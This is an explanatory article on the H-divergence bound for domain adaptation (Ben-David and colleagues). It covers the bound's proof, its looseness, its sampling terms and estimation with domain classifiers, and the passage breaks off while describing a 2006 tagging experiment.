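# The H-divergence bound on target error and its joint-error term

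## What problem does the bound address, and what does it say?

The H-divergence bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory about classifiers trained on one body of data and used on another. It is a founding result of domain adaptation, the part of machine learning that studies this problem. The theorem bounds a classifier's error rate on the new data by the sum of three quantities. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published a first version in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), and a slightly larger group gave the theorem its usual form in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010).

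Both papers introduce the problem with a spam filter. An email provider trains a filter on a large collection of messages that its current users have marked as spam or legitimate. Then a new user signs up. People mostly agree on what counts as spam, so the old labels should be of some use, but the new user has different correspondents and interests, and so receives a different mix of messages. The provider wants to know how often the filter will misclassify this user's mail, but it cannot count the mistakes because the user has not marked any messages yet.

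This problem arose in practice in spam filtering. Bickel and Scheffer (2006), in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*, used labelled messages from public sources and unlabelled messages from users' inboxes. They found that filters that corrected for the difference between the two did better than filters that ignored it. Language processing has the same difficulty. Labelled text tends to come from a few genres, such as financial news, but people may need a grammatical tagger for biomedical abstracts.

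### The setting and its terms

X denotes the set of all possible inputs, here all possible emails. In the 2010 paper, a domain is a probability distribution D over X paired with a labelling function f that gives the correct label of each input. The source domain (D_S, f_S) supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain (D_T, f_T) is where the classifier will be used. In the example, D_S describes how often each kind of message reaches the existing users, and D_T describes how often it reaches the new user.

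The labelling function f is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. It may also take values in between. For example, if seven in ten recipients of a newsletter would call it spam, then f(x) = 0.7 for that newsletter.

A hypothesis h is a classifier, a function that gives every input the label 0 or 1. The hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers the learner may choose from. For example, H could be the set of all filters that assign a weight to each word, add up the weights of the words in a message and flag the message if the total passes some threshold.

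The source error of h is the probability that it gives the wrong label on an input from the source domain:

ε_S(h) = E_{x∼D_S} |h(x) − f_S(x)|

A filter that mislabels 2% of the existing users' messages has a source error of 0.02. The target error ε_T(h) is defined the same way using D_T and f_T, so it is the share of the new user's mail that the filter mislabels.

The last term to define is the VC dimension of H, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It measures how rich the class is by the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, the VC dimension is 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle but cannot produce every labelling of any set of four points. For intervals on a line, it is 2.

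### Why a test on source data does not settle the matter

When training and future data come from one distribution, the VC dimension gives a guarantee. In the form that Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, present, a class of VC dimension d and a training sample of m examples satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in H at once,

true error ≤ training error + √( (4/m) · (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) )

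For straight lines in a plane (d = 3) and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 12 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 1.4 points with a million. A held-out test, on labelled messages that the learner never saw, needs fewer examples because it evaluates only one fixed filter. With 10,000 messages, its margin is about 1.4 points at the same level of confidence.

Testing a classifier on held-out source data estimates only its source error. Redko and colleagues describe a user who trains a spam filter on a company mailbox and then imports its settings at home, where the filter marks much of the personal mail as spam. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that order confirmations from shops make up 0.5% of the mail at work and 30% of the mail at home, and that the filter flags every one of them. This mistake adds half a percentage point to the error at work and 30 points to the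 error at home. Another filter that handles order confirmations correctly but makes a few more mistakes elsewhere could score the same on the held-out company mail, so a test at work could miss the problem.

A larger test set would only measure the half point more precisely. If some kind of message never occurs in the source, even unlimited source data cannot determine its correct label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes two target problems that agree on everything observable in the source but differ on a region the source does not cover. A learner with only source data cannot guarantee low error on both. Any guarantee about the target must therefore take into account how the two domains are related.

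### The bound

The theorem does this with two added terms. For every classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

The middle term is half the HΔH-divergence, a distance between the two input distributions that depends on the class H:

d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) = 2 · sup_{h, h′ ∈ H} | Pr_{x∼D_S}[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_{x∼D_T}[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |

Here "sup" can be read as "the largest value of". Any two filters in H disagree on some fraction of the existing users' mail and some fraction of the new user's mail. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of filters. The symbol Δ stands for the symmetric difference of two sets, which for two classifiers is the set of inputs on which they disagree. Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct labels, so unlabelled messages from both domains are enough to estimate the divergence.

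The last term, λ, is the joint error:

λ = min_{h ∈ H} [ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ]

The classifier in H that attains this minimum is called the ideal joint hypothesis, h*, and λ is the sum of its error rates on the two domains. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both the old mail and the new. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the source alone then cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier.

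| Term | What it is | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_S(h) | error rate of h on the source | labelled source data |
| ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) | largest difference between the domains in how often two classifiers from H disagree | unlabelled data from source and target |
| λ | source error plus target error of the best single classifier | labelled data from source and target |

Suppose the filter errs on 2% of the existing users' mail. Suppose that the pair of filters whose disagreement rate differs most between the two sets of mail disagrees on 3% of the existing users' mail and 20% of the new user's, a difference of 0.17. Suppose also that the filter in the class with the lowest combined error errs on 2% of the existing users' mail and 3% of the new user's, a sum of 0.05. The bound on the target error is then 0.02 + 0.17 + 0.05 = 0.24, though the actual error may be far lower. Before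 the new user has labelled any mail, the provider can estimate the first two terms but must assume the third.

The guarantee is thus relative, and the 2010 paper presents it that way. The paper assumes that the samples from each domain are independent draws from that domain's distribution, but it assumes no particular relation between the two domains. An absolute limit on the target error would need such a relation, so the paper instead gives a limit that depends on the performance of a benchmark, the ideal joint hypothesis. Because the theorem assumes no relation between the domains, it also does not require covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label of each input stays the same. The labelling functions may differ, and λ has to account for the effect of that difference.

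The published 2010 theorem uses the divergence measured on samples and adds a term for sampling error that depends on the VC dimension. The version above, which uses the true divergence, is a step in its proof.

### The earlier attempt with total variation

Before they reach this theorem, Ben-David and colleagues prove a simpler one, which compares the two domains directly and makes no use of a hypothesis class:

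ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_{D_S}|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_{D_T}|f_S(x) − f_T(x)| }

The quantity d_1 is the total variation, or L1, distance. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any measurable set of inputs. The last term is the average gap between the two labelling functions, taken over source inputs or target inputs, whichever is smaller. If the new user disagrees with the existing users about 3% of the messages, this term is at most 0.03.

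The proof passes from source to target in two moves. It first keeps the source inputs and replaces the source's labelling function by the target's. This can raise the error of h by no more than the average gap between the two functions on source inputs. Then it keeps the target's labelling function and replaces the source inputs by target inputs. If φ_S and φ_T are the densities of the two distributions, the second move changes the error by at most

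∫ |φ_S(x) − φ_T(x)| · |h(x) − f_T(x)| dx ≤ ∫ |φ_S(x) − φ_T(x)| dx = d_1(D_S, D_T)

because |h(x) − f_T(x)| is never more than 1. Making the two moves in the opposite order gives the version with the gap averaged over target inputs. (The second move is generous. Since |h − f_T| lies between 0 and 1, half of d_1 would already be enough.)

The authors expected the gap between the labelling functions to be small in practice, and their two objections to this bound both concern d_1.

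One problem with this distance is that it can't be estimated reliably from finite samples when the distributions may be arbitrary. For example, almost every email is unique, so two samples from the same mailbox have hardly any messages in common. The set of messages in the first sample then has probability 1 in that sample and close to 0 in the other, so the measured distance is near its maximum even though the true distance is zero. *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) cites a theorem that, with n possible inputs, every test based on samples will probably fail to distinguish some pair of distributions at a distance of at least 1/3, unless the sample size is on the order of n^(2/3). A million possible inputs would therefore require samples of roughly ten thousand, and for infinitely many inputs no finite sample is large enough.

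The other objection is that total variation is needlessly strict, because it counts differences even on sets of inputs that no classifier under consideration could pick out. Kifer and colleagues mention two distributions over the real numbers that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal is a 5, yet have a total variation distance of 0.2. A classifier that labels numbers by whether they exceed a threshold could perform almost identically on both. A distance restricted to the sets that matter for H is never larger than total variation, is often much smaller, and can be estimated from samples when H has finite VC dimension. However, part of the bound still depends on target labels. This part is the gap between f_S and f_T in the simpler theorem and λ in its successor.

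### From change detection to the 2010 theorem

The restricted distance came from work on databases. Kifer and colleagues wanted to detect changes in the process that generates a data stream, such as a change in the distribution of strengths of metal beams leaving a factory. They compared a fixed window of early data with a sliding window of recent data and looked only for changes that a user would care about. For a chosen collection of sets 𝒜, they defined the 𝒜-distance between two distributions as twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions give to the same set in 𝒜. The factor of 2 in the later divergences follows this definition.

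In 2006 Ben-David and colleagues took 𝒜 to be the collection of sets that contains, for each classifier in H, the set of inputs it labels 1. The resulting distance is the H-divergence, d_H. Their setting was narrower than the later one because both domains shared a single labelling function, and "domain" meant only a distribution over inputs. They mainly wanted to know how to choose a feature map, a function that turns raw inputs into the representation the classifier uses. Their bound already had the three parts, with d_H as the divergence and with λ, which they assumed to be small for realistic problems.

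That divergence was the wrong one, because the proof has to compare how often two classifiers disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. The set on which two classifiers disagree is usually not one that a single classifier in H can mark out. For example, two linear classifiers whose boundaries cross in a plane disagree on a pair of opposite wedges, and no single line separates those wedges from the rest. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) corrected the error by replacing d_H with ½ d_HΔH, and noted it in a footnote to the appendix. It also gave each domain its own labelling function. The 2010 journal article combined and extended the two conference papers, and is the version that later authors usually cite.

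The three-part form is still used. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a close variant in which the divergence compares the classifier in use with every other member of the class, but the joint error is unchanged. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) credits the 2006 and 2010 papers with the decomposition, but argues that existing domain adaptation theory is insufficient for analysing the error of models pre-trained on other data.

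## Why does the bound hold, and how close is it to the true error?

The proof is short and uses only the definition of the HΔH-divergence and one elementary fact about error rates. The bound can be far above the true error, and going through the proof step by step shows where the excess comes from.

### The proof

Write ε_S(h, h′) for the probability that two classifiers h and h′ give different labels to an input from the source, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same probability in the target. For any input x and any labelling function f, the triangle inequality for numbers gives

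|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ |h(x) − h′(x)| + |h′(x) − f(x)|

If the correct label is always 0 or 1, then whenever h mislabels x, either h′ mislabels it too or the two classifiers disagree about it. Averaging over the inputs of one domain shows that the error of h is at most its rate of disagreement with h′ plus the error of h′, which is the triangle inequality for classification error.

Ben-David and colleagues use the ideal joint hypothesis h* as the go-between. In the target,

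ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)

The last term is a rate of disagreement between two classifiers, so it does not involve the correct labels. The next step exchanges this disagreement in the target for disagreement in the source:

ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)| ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

The first inequality holds for any two numbers. The second holds because h and h* both belong to H, and half the divergence is by definition the largest such difference over all pairs in H. Finally, the triangle inequality in the source, this time with the labelling function f_S in the middle, gives

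ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*)

Two classifiers that are both nearly always right cannot disagree often. Substituting each inequality into the one before it,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

and the last two terms add up to λ.

The invented spam figures from the previous section illustrate these steps. The filters h and h* each misclassify 2% of the existing users' mail, so they disagree on at most 4% of it. For any pair of filters, the disagreement rate differs by at most 17 percentage points between the two sets of mail, so h and h* disagree on at most 21% of the new user's mail. Since h* misclassifies 3% of that mail, h misclassifies at most 24%.

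Any other member of H could replace the ideal joint hypothesis in the proof, and the bound would then contain the sum of that member's source and target errors. The proof uses the ideal joint hypothesis because it minimizes this sum. We don't need to know which classifier it is, and if no member of H attains the infimum, members that come arbitrarily close to it are enough.

The proof compares h* with f_S on the source domain and with f_T on the target domain, rather than comparing f_S with f_T directly. This is how the target labels enter λ. Ben-David and colleagues add that λ is a sum of two errors because classification error obeys the triangle inequality, and that other losses lead to other forms.

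### Why the divergence runs over disagreement sets

The 2006 version, which used d_H, has a mistake in the exchange step. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that d_H limits how much the probability that h and h* disagree can differ between the domains. This is valid if H contains a classifier that outputs 1 exactly where h and h* disagree, but H usually doesn't contain one.

The theorem can then fail completely, as a constructed example shows. Suppose H contains just two spam filters, one that flags every message with an attachment and one that flags every message from an unknown sender. Half of the existing users' messages have an attachment and come from an unknown sender, and the other half have neither feature. Half of the new user's messages have an attachment but come from a known sender, and the other half come from an unknown sender without an attachment. For all users, a message is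 spam exactly when its sender is unknown.

The attachment filter makes no mistakes on the existing users' mail and mislabels every message of the new user. Yet each filter flags half the mail in both domains, so d_H is zero. The other filter is always right, so λ is zero as well. The 2006 inequality therefore gives an upper bound of 0 on the target error, which is actually 1. With the HΔH-divergence, the bound is 1, because the two filters agree on all of the existing users' mail and disagree on all of the new user's, which makes the divergence 2 and half of it 1.

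The original version of the bound still holds for some classes, such as thresholds on a line. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, which is one half-line with another removed. The probability of an interval can therefore differ between the domains by at most d_H, which is twice the largest difference for a half-line.

In their 2007 correction, Blitzer and colleagues treat HΔH as a class of classifiers, where each member labels an input 1 when a particular pair of classifiers from H disagrees on it. The exchange step then holds by definition. In the main text they call their theorem essentially a restatement of the 2006 one with "a small correction". The change to the proof is small, but in the example of the two filters it raises the bound from 0 to 1. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) still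 presents the old version, with d_H, as the classical result.

### An example with two overlapping intervals

A one-dimensional example shows how far the corrected bound can exceed the true error even when every quantity in it is known exactly. Source inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and target inputs are uniform on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. H is the class of threshold classifiers. The classifier with threshold t labels an input 1 if it is at least t, and 0 otherwise. The correct threshold is 0.6 in the source and 0.7 in the target.

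A learner with plenty of source data will choose the threshold 0.6, which has no source error. This threshold has a target error of 0.1 because it mislabels the inputs between 0.6 and 0.7, which make up a tenth of the target.

Any threshold t between 0.6 and 0.7 misclassifies a fraction t − 0.6 of the source and 0.7 − t of the target, so its two errors sum to 0.1. Thresholds outside this range have a larger sum, so the joint error λ is 0.1.

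For the divergence, two thresholds a < b disagree on the interval [a, b). The interval [0, 0.5) has probability 0.5 in the source and 0 in the target, and no interval shows a larger difference. Half the divergence is therefore 0.5, and the bound is

0 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6

This is six times the true error, and worse than the error rate of 0.5 that anyone could achieve by tossing a coin.

The entire excess comes from the divergence. The two input distributions have the same density between 0.5 and 1, and both correct thresholds lie in that range. The thresholds 0.6 and 0.7 disagree on exactly a tenth of the inputs in each domain, so replacing target disagreement with source disagreement changes nothing for this pair. The divergence reaches 0.5 only by comparing classifiers such as those with thresholds 0 and 0.5. The classifier with threshold 0 labels every input 1 and has a source error of 0.6.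 Classifiers with thresholds near 0.6 or 0.7 make no mistakes in [0, 0.5), but the bound still includes the full difference between the distributions on that interval.

The interval [1, 1.5), which only the target covers, has the same effect. Good classifiers make no mistakes there either, but its probability is 0.5 in the target and 0 in the source. The proof only requires a limit on how far disagreement in the target can exceed disagreement in the source, so one could refine the bound by ignoring sets like [0, 0.5), where the source has the higher probability. This refinement doesn't help in this example, because [1, 1.5) gives the same difference of 0.5.

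Leaving out classifiers with high source error tightens the bound. The theorem holds for any class, so it also holds for the smaller class of thresholds with a source error of at most 0.1, which are the thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7. Any two of these disagree only where the two distributions have equal density, so the divergence is zero. λ is still 0.1, and the bound equals the true error. If the class allows source errors of up to 0.2, the thresholds run from 0.4 to 0.8, and the interval [0.4, 0.5) adds 0.1 to the bound, raising it to 0.2.

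*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) applies this idea to neural networks by computing the divergence only over those whose source error plus a weighted distance between the domains' learned features stays below a set level. This restriction raises λ if it excludes the classifiers that do well on both domains. Breitholtz and Johansson object that a suitable subset of neural networks is generally hard to find.

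The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a different remedy. It attributes the looseness to taking the largest value over both classifiers in the pair. Since the trained classifier is known, one can hold it fixed and vary only the other, as Stavropoulos does. The result is never larger than half the HΔH-divergence and can be much smaller. In the example, however, it is no smaller, because one bad classifier in the comparison is enough to produce the same difference. The thresholds 0.6 and 0 disagree on [0, 0.6), which has probability 0.6 in the source and 0.1 in the target, so the difference is again 0.5.

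### Errors that the proof counts twice

The two uses of the triangle inequality can also lose something. If the correct labels are always 0 or 1, the loss has an exact expression:

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + λ + [ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)] − 2 Pr_T[h right, h* wrong] − 2 Pr_S[h wrong, h* wrong]

The theorem replaces the bracketed expression with its largest possible value and drops the two subtracted terms. The second of these terms covers source inputs that both h and h* get wrong. The proof counts these inputs twice, once as errors of h and once as errors of h*, even though the two classifiers agree on them.

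This slack remains even without any shift. Suppose the source and target are identical and the best classifier in H errs on 5% of inputs. The divergence is zero and λ is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The bound for that classifier is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, three times its true error. The excess is therefore small when some classifier is nearly perfect on both domains, and it grows as the best classifier's error rises.

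If λ is zero, h* is never wrong, and both subtracted terms vanish. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, raise a different objection to this favourable case. When h* makes no errors, disagreement with h* is the same thing as error. Before the divergence enters, the chain of inequalities then reduces to

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + |ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)|

which holds for any two numbers. Everything the theorem adds lies in the next step, which replaces the actual gap by the largest gap over the class. Burns and Steinhardt conclude that the bound can be uninformative even if a flexible class of neural networks makes λ small.

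The final inequality is useful because the largest disagreement gap can be studied without target labels, while the actual error gap cannot. But for flexible classes, the bound often rules out almost no values of the target error. A class rich enough to fit both domains perfectly will often also contain a classifier that agrees with h* on the source and disagrees with it on most of the target, which makes half the divergence close to 1.

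### What finite samples add

So far the divergence has been the true one. In practice there are only samples, and the 2010 paper's Theorem 2 accounts for this. Let U_S and U_T be unlabelled samples of m′ inputs from each domain, let d̂_HΔH be the divergence computed from the samples, and let d be the VC dimension of H. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH(U_S, U_T) + 4 √( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ

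The square-root term allows for sampling error in the divergence. It shrinks as the samples grow and is larger for richer classes, because a richer class is more likely to contain a pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate differs by chance between the two samples.

The paper's own experiments show how large this allowance is. Ben-David and colleagues classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative using linear classifiers on the counts of 1,600 words and word pairs, a class with d = 1,601. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With m′ = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is

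4 √( (3,202 × 9.21 + 3.69) / 5,000 ) ≈ 9.7

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound that includes a term of 9.7 rules out no possible value. The term falls below 1 only at about 727,000 unlabelled examples per domain and reaches 0.1 at roughly 98 million.

The paper acknowledges that it has far too little data for the theorem to give meaningful numbers. It uses the theorem to predict how the error would change with the distance between domains and the amounts of data, and the approximation it plots leaves out the sampling term.

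Part of the 9.7 is avoidable. It comes from a lemma that says the true divergence exceeds the measured one by at most 4 times the square root. The theorem uses only half the divergence, so a constant of 2 would be enough. The printed theorem keeps the 4, which is valid but larger than necessary.

The factor 2d comes from the VC dimension of HΔH, the class to which the lemma applies. Ben-David and colleagues state that this dimension is at most twice that of H, reasoning that every member of HΔH is a network of linear threshold units with two hidden units. This describes disagreements between linear classifiers, but the theorem covers every class of finite VC dimension.

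A counting argument gives a weaker factor that holds in general. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways when n ≥ d. Each pair of labellings determines one pattern of disagreement, so HΔH produces at most (en/d)^(2d) patterns. Dvir and Moran (2018), in *A Sauer-Shelah-Perles Lemma for Sumsets*, state this as a simple corollary and note its use by Blumer and colleagues in 1989.

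Now suppose that HΔH could label some set of 10d points in every possible way. It would then produce 2^(10d) patterns, which is 1,024^d. But it can produce at most (10e)^(2d) patterns, which is about 739^d. This is a contradiction, so the VC dimension of HΔH is below 10d.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) takes the factor of 10 as known and credits it to Vidyasagar. Coregliano and Malliaris (2026), in *Some model-theoretic consequences of high-arity uniform convergence, part I*, reduce it to about 9.09, again by squaring the number of labellings. The table shows what each choice means for the review data.

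| Constant and VC dimension of HΔH | Sampling term with 5,000 examples per domain | Examples per domain for a term of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2d, as printed | 9.7 | 98 million |
| 2 and 2d | 4.9 | 23 million |
| 2 and 10d | 10.9 | 124 million |

The smaller constant and the larger dimension nearly cancel, so the printed figure is about the right size for a guarantee of this kind.

Theorem 2 also includes the true source error. If only the training error is known, the bound must add the allowance for one-domain learning from the previous section, which is about 2.6 with the 1,600 labelled reviews available for each product type. Measuring the source error on held-out data avoids most of this allowance, but no similar method exists for the HΔH-divergence, which is defined over all pairs of hypotheses in the class.

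### Bounds computed for neural networks

These sampling terms are far larger for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson cite a result that the VC dimension of a common family of networks grows at least in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers times a logarithmic factor. Under the theorem as printed, a class of VC dimension one million would need about 83 billion unlabelled examples per domain to reduce the sampling term to 0.1.

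Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 bounds on target error from the domain adaptation literature, including the 2006 and 2010 versions of this one. None of the papers that introduced these bounds had computed their full values. Breitholtz and Johansson could not evaluate the HΔH bound for neural networks because finding the largest disagreement gap over all pairs of networks is intractable, and an approximate search may underestimate the gap too much to guarantee the bound.

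They turned instead to four PAC-Bayes bounds. These apply to a classifier drawn at random from a distribution over network weights, and their sampling term depends on how far training has moved that distribution from one chosen beforehand, called the prior. They tested the bounds on two image tasks. The first was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with the source and target containing different proportions of plain digits and digits blended into photographs. The second was to recognise chest X-rays without findings, using images from two collections. They made both tasks favourable by using the same labelling rule in both domains and including every kind of target input in the source.

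All four bounds came out above 1, and the sampling terms accounted for much of the excess. Some of the bounds became informative when Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to choose the prior, by training the network on it for one pass and centring the prior on the resulting weights. The tightest bound, like that of Ben-David and colleagues, was the sum of a source error, a difference in disagreement rates and a term that depends on target labels. Breitholtz and Johansson had to supply the target labels to compute that last term, which could make up most of the bound when the source error, the disagreement and the sampling term were all small.

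## What does the HΔH-divergence measure, and how is it estimated?

The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest change, from source to target, in how often two classifiers from H disagree. That change is between 0 and 1, so the divergence is between 0 and 2. Differences between the domains that don't change any pair's disagreement rate don't affect the divergence.

### How the value depends on the hypothesis class

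The divergence between two fixed distributions depends on H and can range from zero to their total variation distance. If H contains only the two constant classifiers, one that flags everything and one that flags nothing, they disagree on every input. Their disagreement rate is therefore the same in both domains, and the divergence is zero for any pair of distributions. The bound is still valid, but λ is usually large because neither classifier predicts the labels well.

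At the other extreme, H contains every measurable function from inputs to labels. Any measurable set is then the disagreement set of two classifiers in H, one that outputs 1 exactly on that set and one that always outputs 0. The divergence then equals the total variation distance d_1, which we cannot estimate reliably from samples. Adding classifiers to H never lowers the divergence, because it only adds pairs to compare.

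Thresholds on a line are between these extremes. For them, d_HΔH compares the source and target probabilities of intervals, while d_H compares only those of half-lines. Suppose the source is uniform on the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and the target is uniform on the interval from 1 to 2. The source and target probabilities of any half-line differ by at most 0.5, so d_H is 1. But the interval from 1 to 2 has probability 0 in the source and 1 in the target, so d_HΔH is 2, its maximum.

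Two domains can also have zero divergence without sharing any inputs. Consider linear classifiers in the plane whose boundaries all pass through the origin. Any two of them disagree on a pair of opposite wedges. If the target is the source rotated by 180 degrees, the rotation swaps the two wedges, so every disagreement rate stays the same. A 90-degree rotation can produce a large divergence. If the source lies close to the horizontal axis, the target lies close to the vertical axis, and two classifiers whose boundaries enclose the vertical axis can disagree on all of the target and none of the source.

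*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) lists two cases in which the HΔH-divergence rises from 0 to 1 while the Wasserstein distance, a geometric measure, falls from 180° to 90°. In another pair, the HΔH-divergence is 1 both times, but the remaining uncertainty about the target labels is 0 in one case and 0.5 in the other. A large divergence therefore does not imply that the target labels are hard to infer.

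Restricting the comparison to a limited class also makes it feasible with realistic amounts of data. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, study half of d_H under the name "fooling distance". In their example, the task is to find out whether a small decision tree can pick out a group that is more common among patients with a certain disease than in the general population.

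Testing whether n-bit strings are uniformly distributed, with distance from uniform measured by total variation, takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about 10^15 for 100 yes-or-no features. If the comparison uses only a class of VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough to detect a difference of ε. For linear classifiers on the same 100 features and ε = 0.1, this is roughly 10,000 samples, up to a constant factor.

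Ben-David and colleagues ended their 2010 paper by asking whether their divergence allows tighter guarantees that depend on the data instead of the VC dimension. Bun and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a related task, in which one of the two distributions is known in full and the tester must decide whether a sample comes from it. Their guarantee uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random labels on inputs from a particular distribution. They also prove that any tester needs at least about the square root of the number of samples in their guarantee.

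### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

The standard estimate trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. It needs no correct labels for the original task:

1. Draw equally many unlabelled inputs from the source and the target.
2. Label every source input 0 and every target input 1.
3. Train a classifier on part of this data to predict the domain.
4. Measure its error rate, err, on the rest.
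5. Compute 2(1 − 2·err).

To see why the formula works, let p be the share of source inputs that the domain classifier labels 1, and q the share of target inputs that it labels 1. Its mistakes are the source inputs labelled 1 and the target inputs labelled 0. With equally many inputs from each domain,

err = ½ (p + 1 − q), so q − p = 1 − 2·err

The difference q − p is the gap between the probabilities that the two samples give to the set the classifier marks out. The H-divergence is twice the largest such gap, so the classifier with the smallest error gives

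d̂_H = 2(1 − 2 · min err)

This equation, Lemma 2 of the 2010 paper, holds exactly for the samples if H is symmetric, meaning that for every classifier in H, the classifier with all labels reversed is also in H. The direction of the gap then doesn't matter.

| Error of the domain classifier | 2(1 − 2·err) | Half of this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

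A domain classifier with an error of 0.5 does no better than guessing, so it has detected no difference between the domains. With an error of 0.05, it correctly identifies the domain of 19 inputs in 20, and the divergence estimate is close to its maximum.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses the common name for this number, the proxy A-distance, after the 𝒜-distance of Kifer and colleagues. The domain classifier in that paper is either a linear support vector machine or a small neural network, and its error is measured on held-out data.

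Separate test data matters because a flexible classifier can memorise its training data. A linear classifier with 1,600 features can usually separate 1,000 training inputs perfectly, whatever their labels. Its training error would be 0, so the divergence estimate would be 2 even if both samples came from the same distribution.

When the two domains' samples differ in size, err should be the average of the domains' separate error rates. Otherwise, if 90% of the inputs come from the source, a classifier that always answers "source" has an error of 0.1, and the formula gives 1.6 even if the two distributions are identical.

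The estimation procedure has hardly changed since 2006. *TMT* (2025), a method for labelling the parts of an image, trains a domain discriminator in this way and uses the proxy A-distance to assess how well knowledge transfers between domains.

### Why the estimate is too low for a guarantee

An upper bound on the target error needs an upper bound on d_HΔH. The domain classifier gives a lower one, for two separate reasons.

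First, training does not usually find the best domain classifier. Ben-David and colleagues point out that for linear classifiers, even approximating the smallest possible error is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. Practitioners instead minimise a convex loss, a penalty on the classifier's scores that is easier to optimise than the number of mistakes. The resulting classifier's error, err, is at least as large as the smallest possible error, so 2(1 − 2·err) is at most d_H, apart from sampling error in the test data.

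Second, d_H is itself at most d_HΔH whenever H contains a constant classifier. A classifier h disagrees with the constant 0 exactly where h outputs 1, so every set used for d_H is also a disagreement set. (Without a constant classifier this can fail. If H contains only one classifier, d_HΔH is zero because the classifier never disagrees with itself, but d_H can be positive.)

The two-filter example from the previous section shows how large the combined gap can be. The existing users' messages have either both an attachment and an unknown sender or neither, while the new user's messages have exactly one of the two. Within each group, the two kinds of message are equally common. Let H be the class of all linear classifiers on these two features.

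Minimizing a standard convex loss, such as the logistic loss, gives each feature a weight of zero here, because attachments and unknown senders are equally common in both domains. The trained domain classifier therefore gives every message the same score and does no better than guessing. The best linear domain classifier labels a message "target" if it has at least one of the features. It correctly labels all the new user's mail and half of the existing users' mail, so its error is 0.25.

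Two linear filters illustrate the HΔH-divergence. One flags messages with at least one of two features, and the other flags messages with both. The filters agree on all of the existing users' mail and disagree on all of the new user's mail.

| Quantity | Value | Contribution to the bound (half) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the trained domain classifier | 0 | 0 |
| d_H, from the best linear domain classifier | 1 | 0.5 |
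| d_HΔH, from the best pair of linear classifiers | 2 | 1 |

Going by the provider's estimate, the two sets of mail would seem indistinguishable, even though they have no kind of message in common. Real data is rarely this symmetric, but both errors always go in the same direction.

"Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation" (2006) states that its approximation does not give a valid upper bound on the target error, and "A Theory of Learning from Different Domains" (2010) sets out each step from the trained estimate to d_HΔH. Both papers still use the estimate because it needs only an ordinary training algorithm, and on product reviews it rose along with the loss from training on one type of product and testing on another.

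Later work often ignores the difference between d_H and the HΔH-divergence. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021), for example, proves Lemma 2 about d_H, then cites it to motivate approximating the HΔH-divergence with a domain classifier's error.

### The 2006 tagging experiment

Ben-David and colleagues tested the estimate on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The source domain was financial news from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the target domain was biomedical abstracts from the MEDLINE database. They trained taggers on 100 labelled sentences of financial news, about 2,500 words, and estimated the distance between the domains using 500,000 unlabelled words from each.

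They compared three representations of the words. The first was the original, with about 3 million yes-or-no features for a word and its context. The second projected these features onto 200 random directions.

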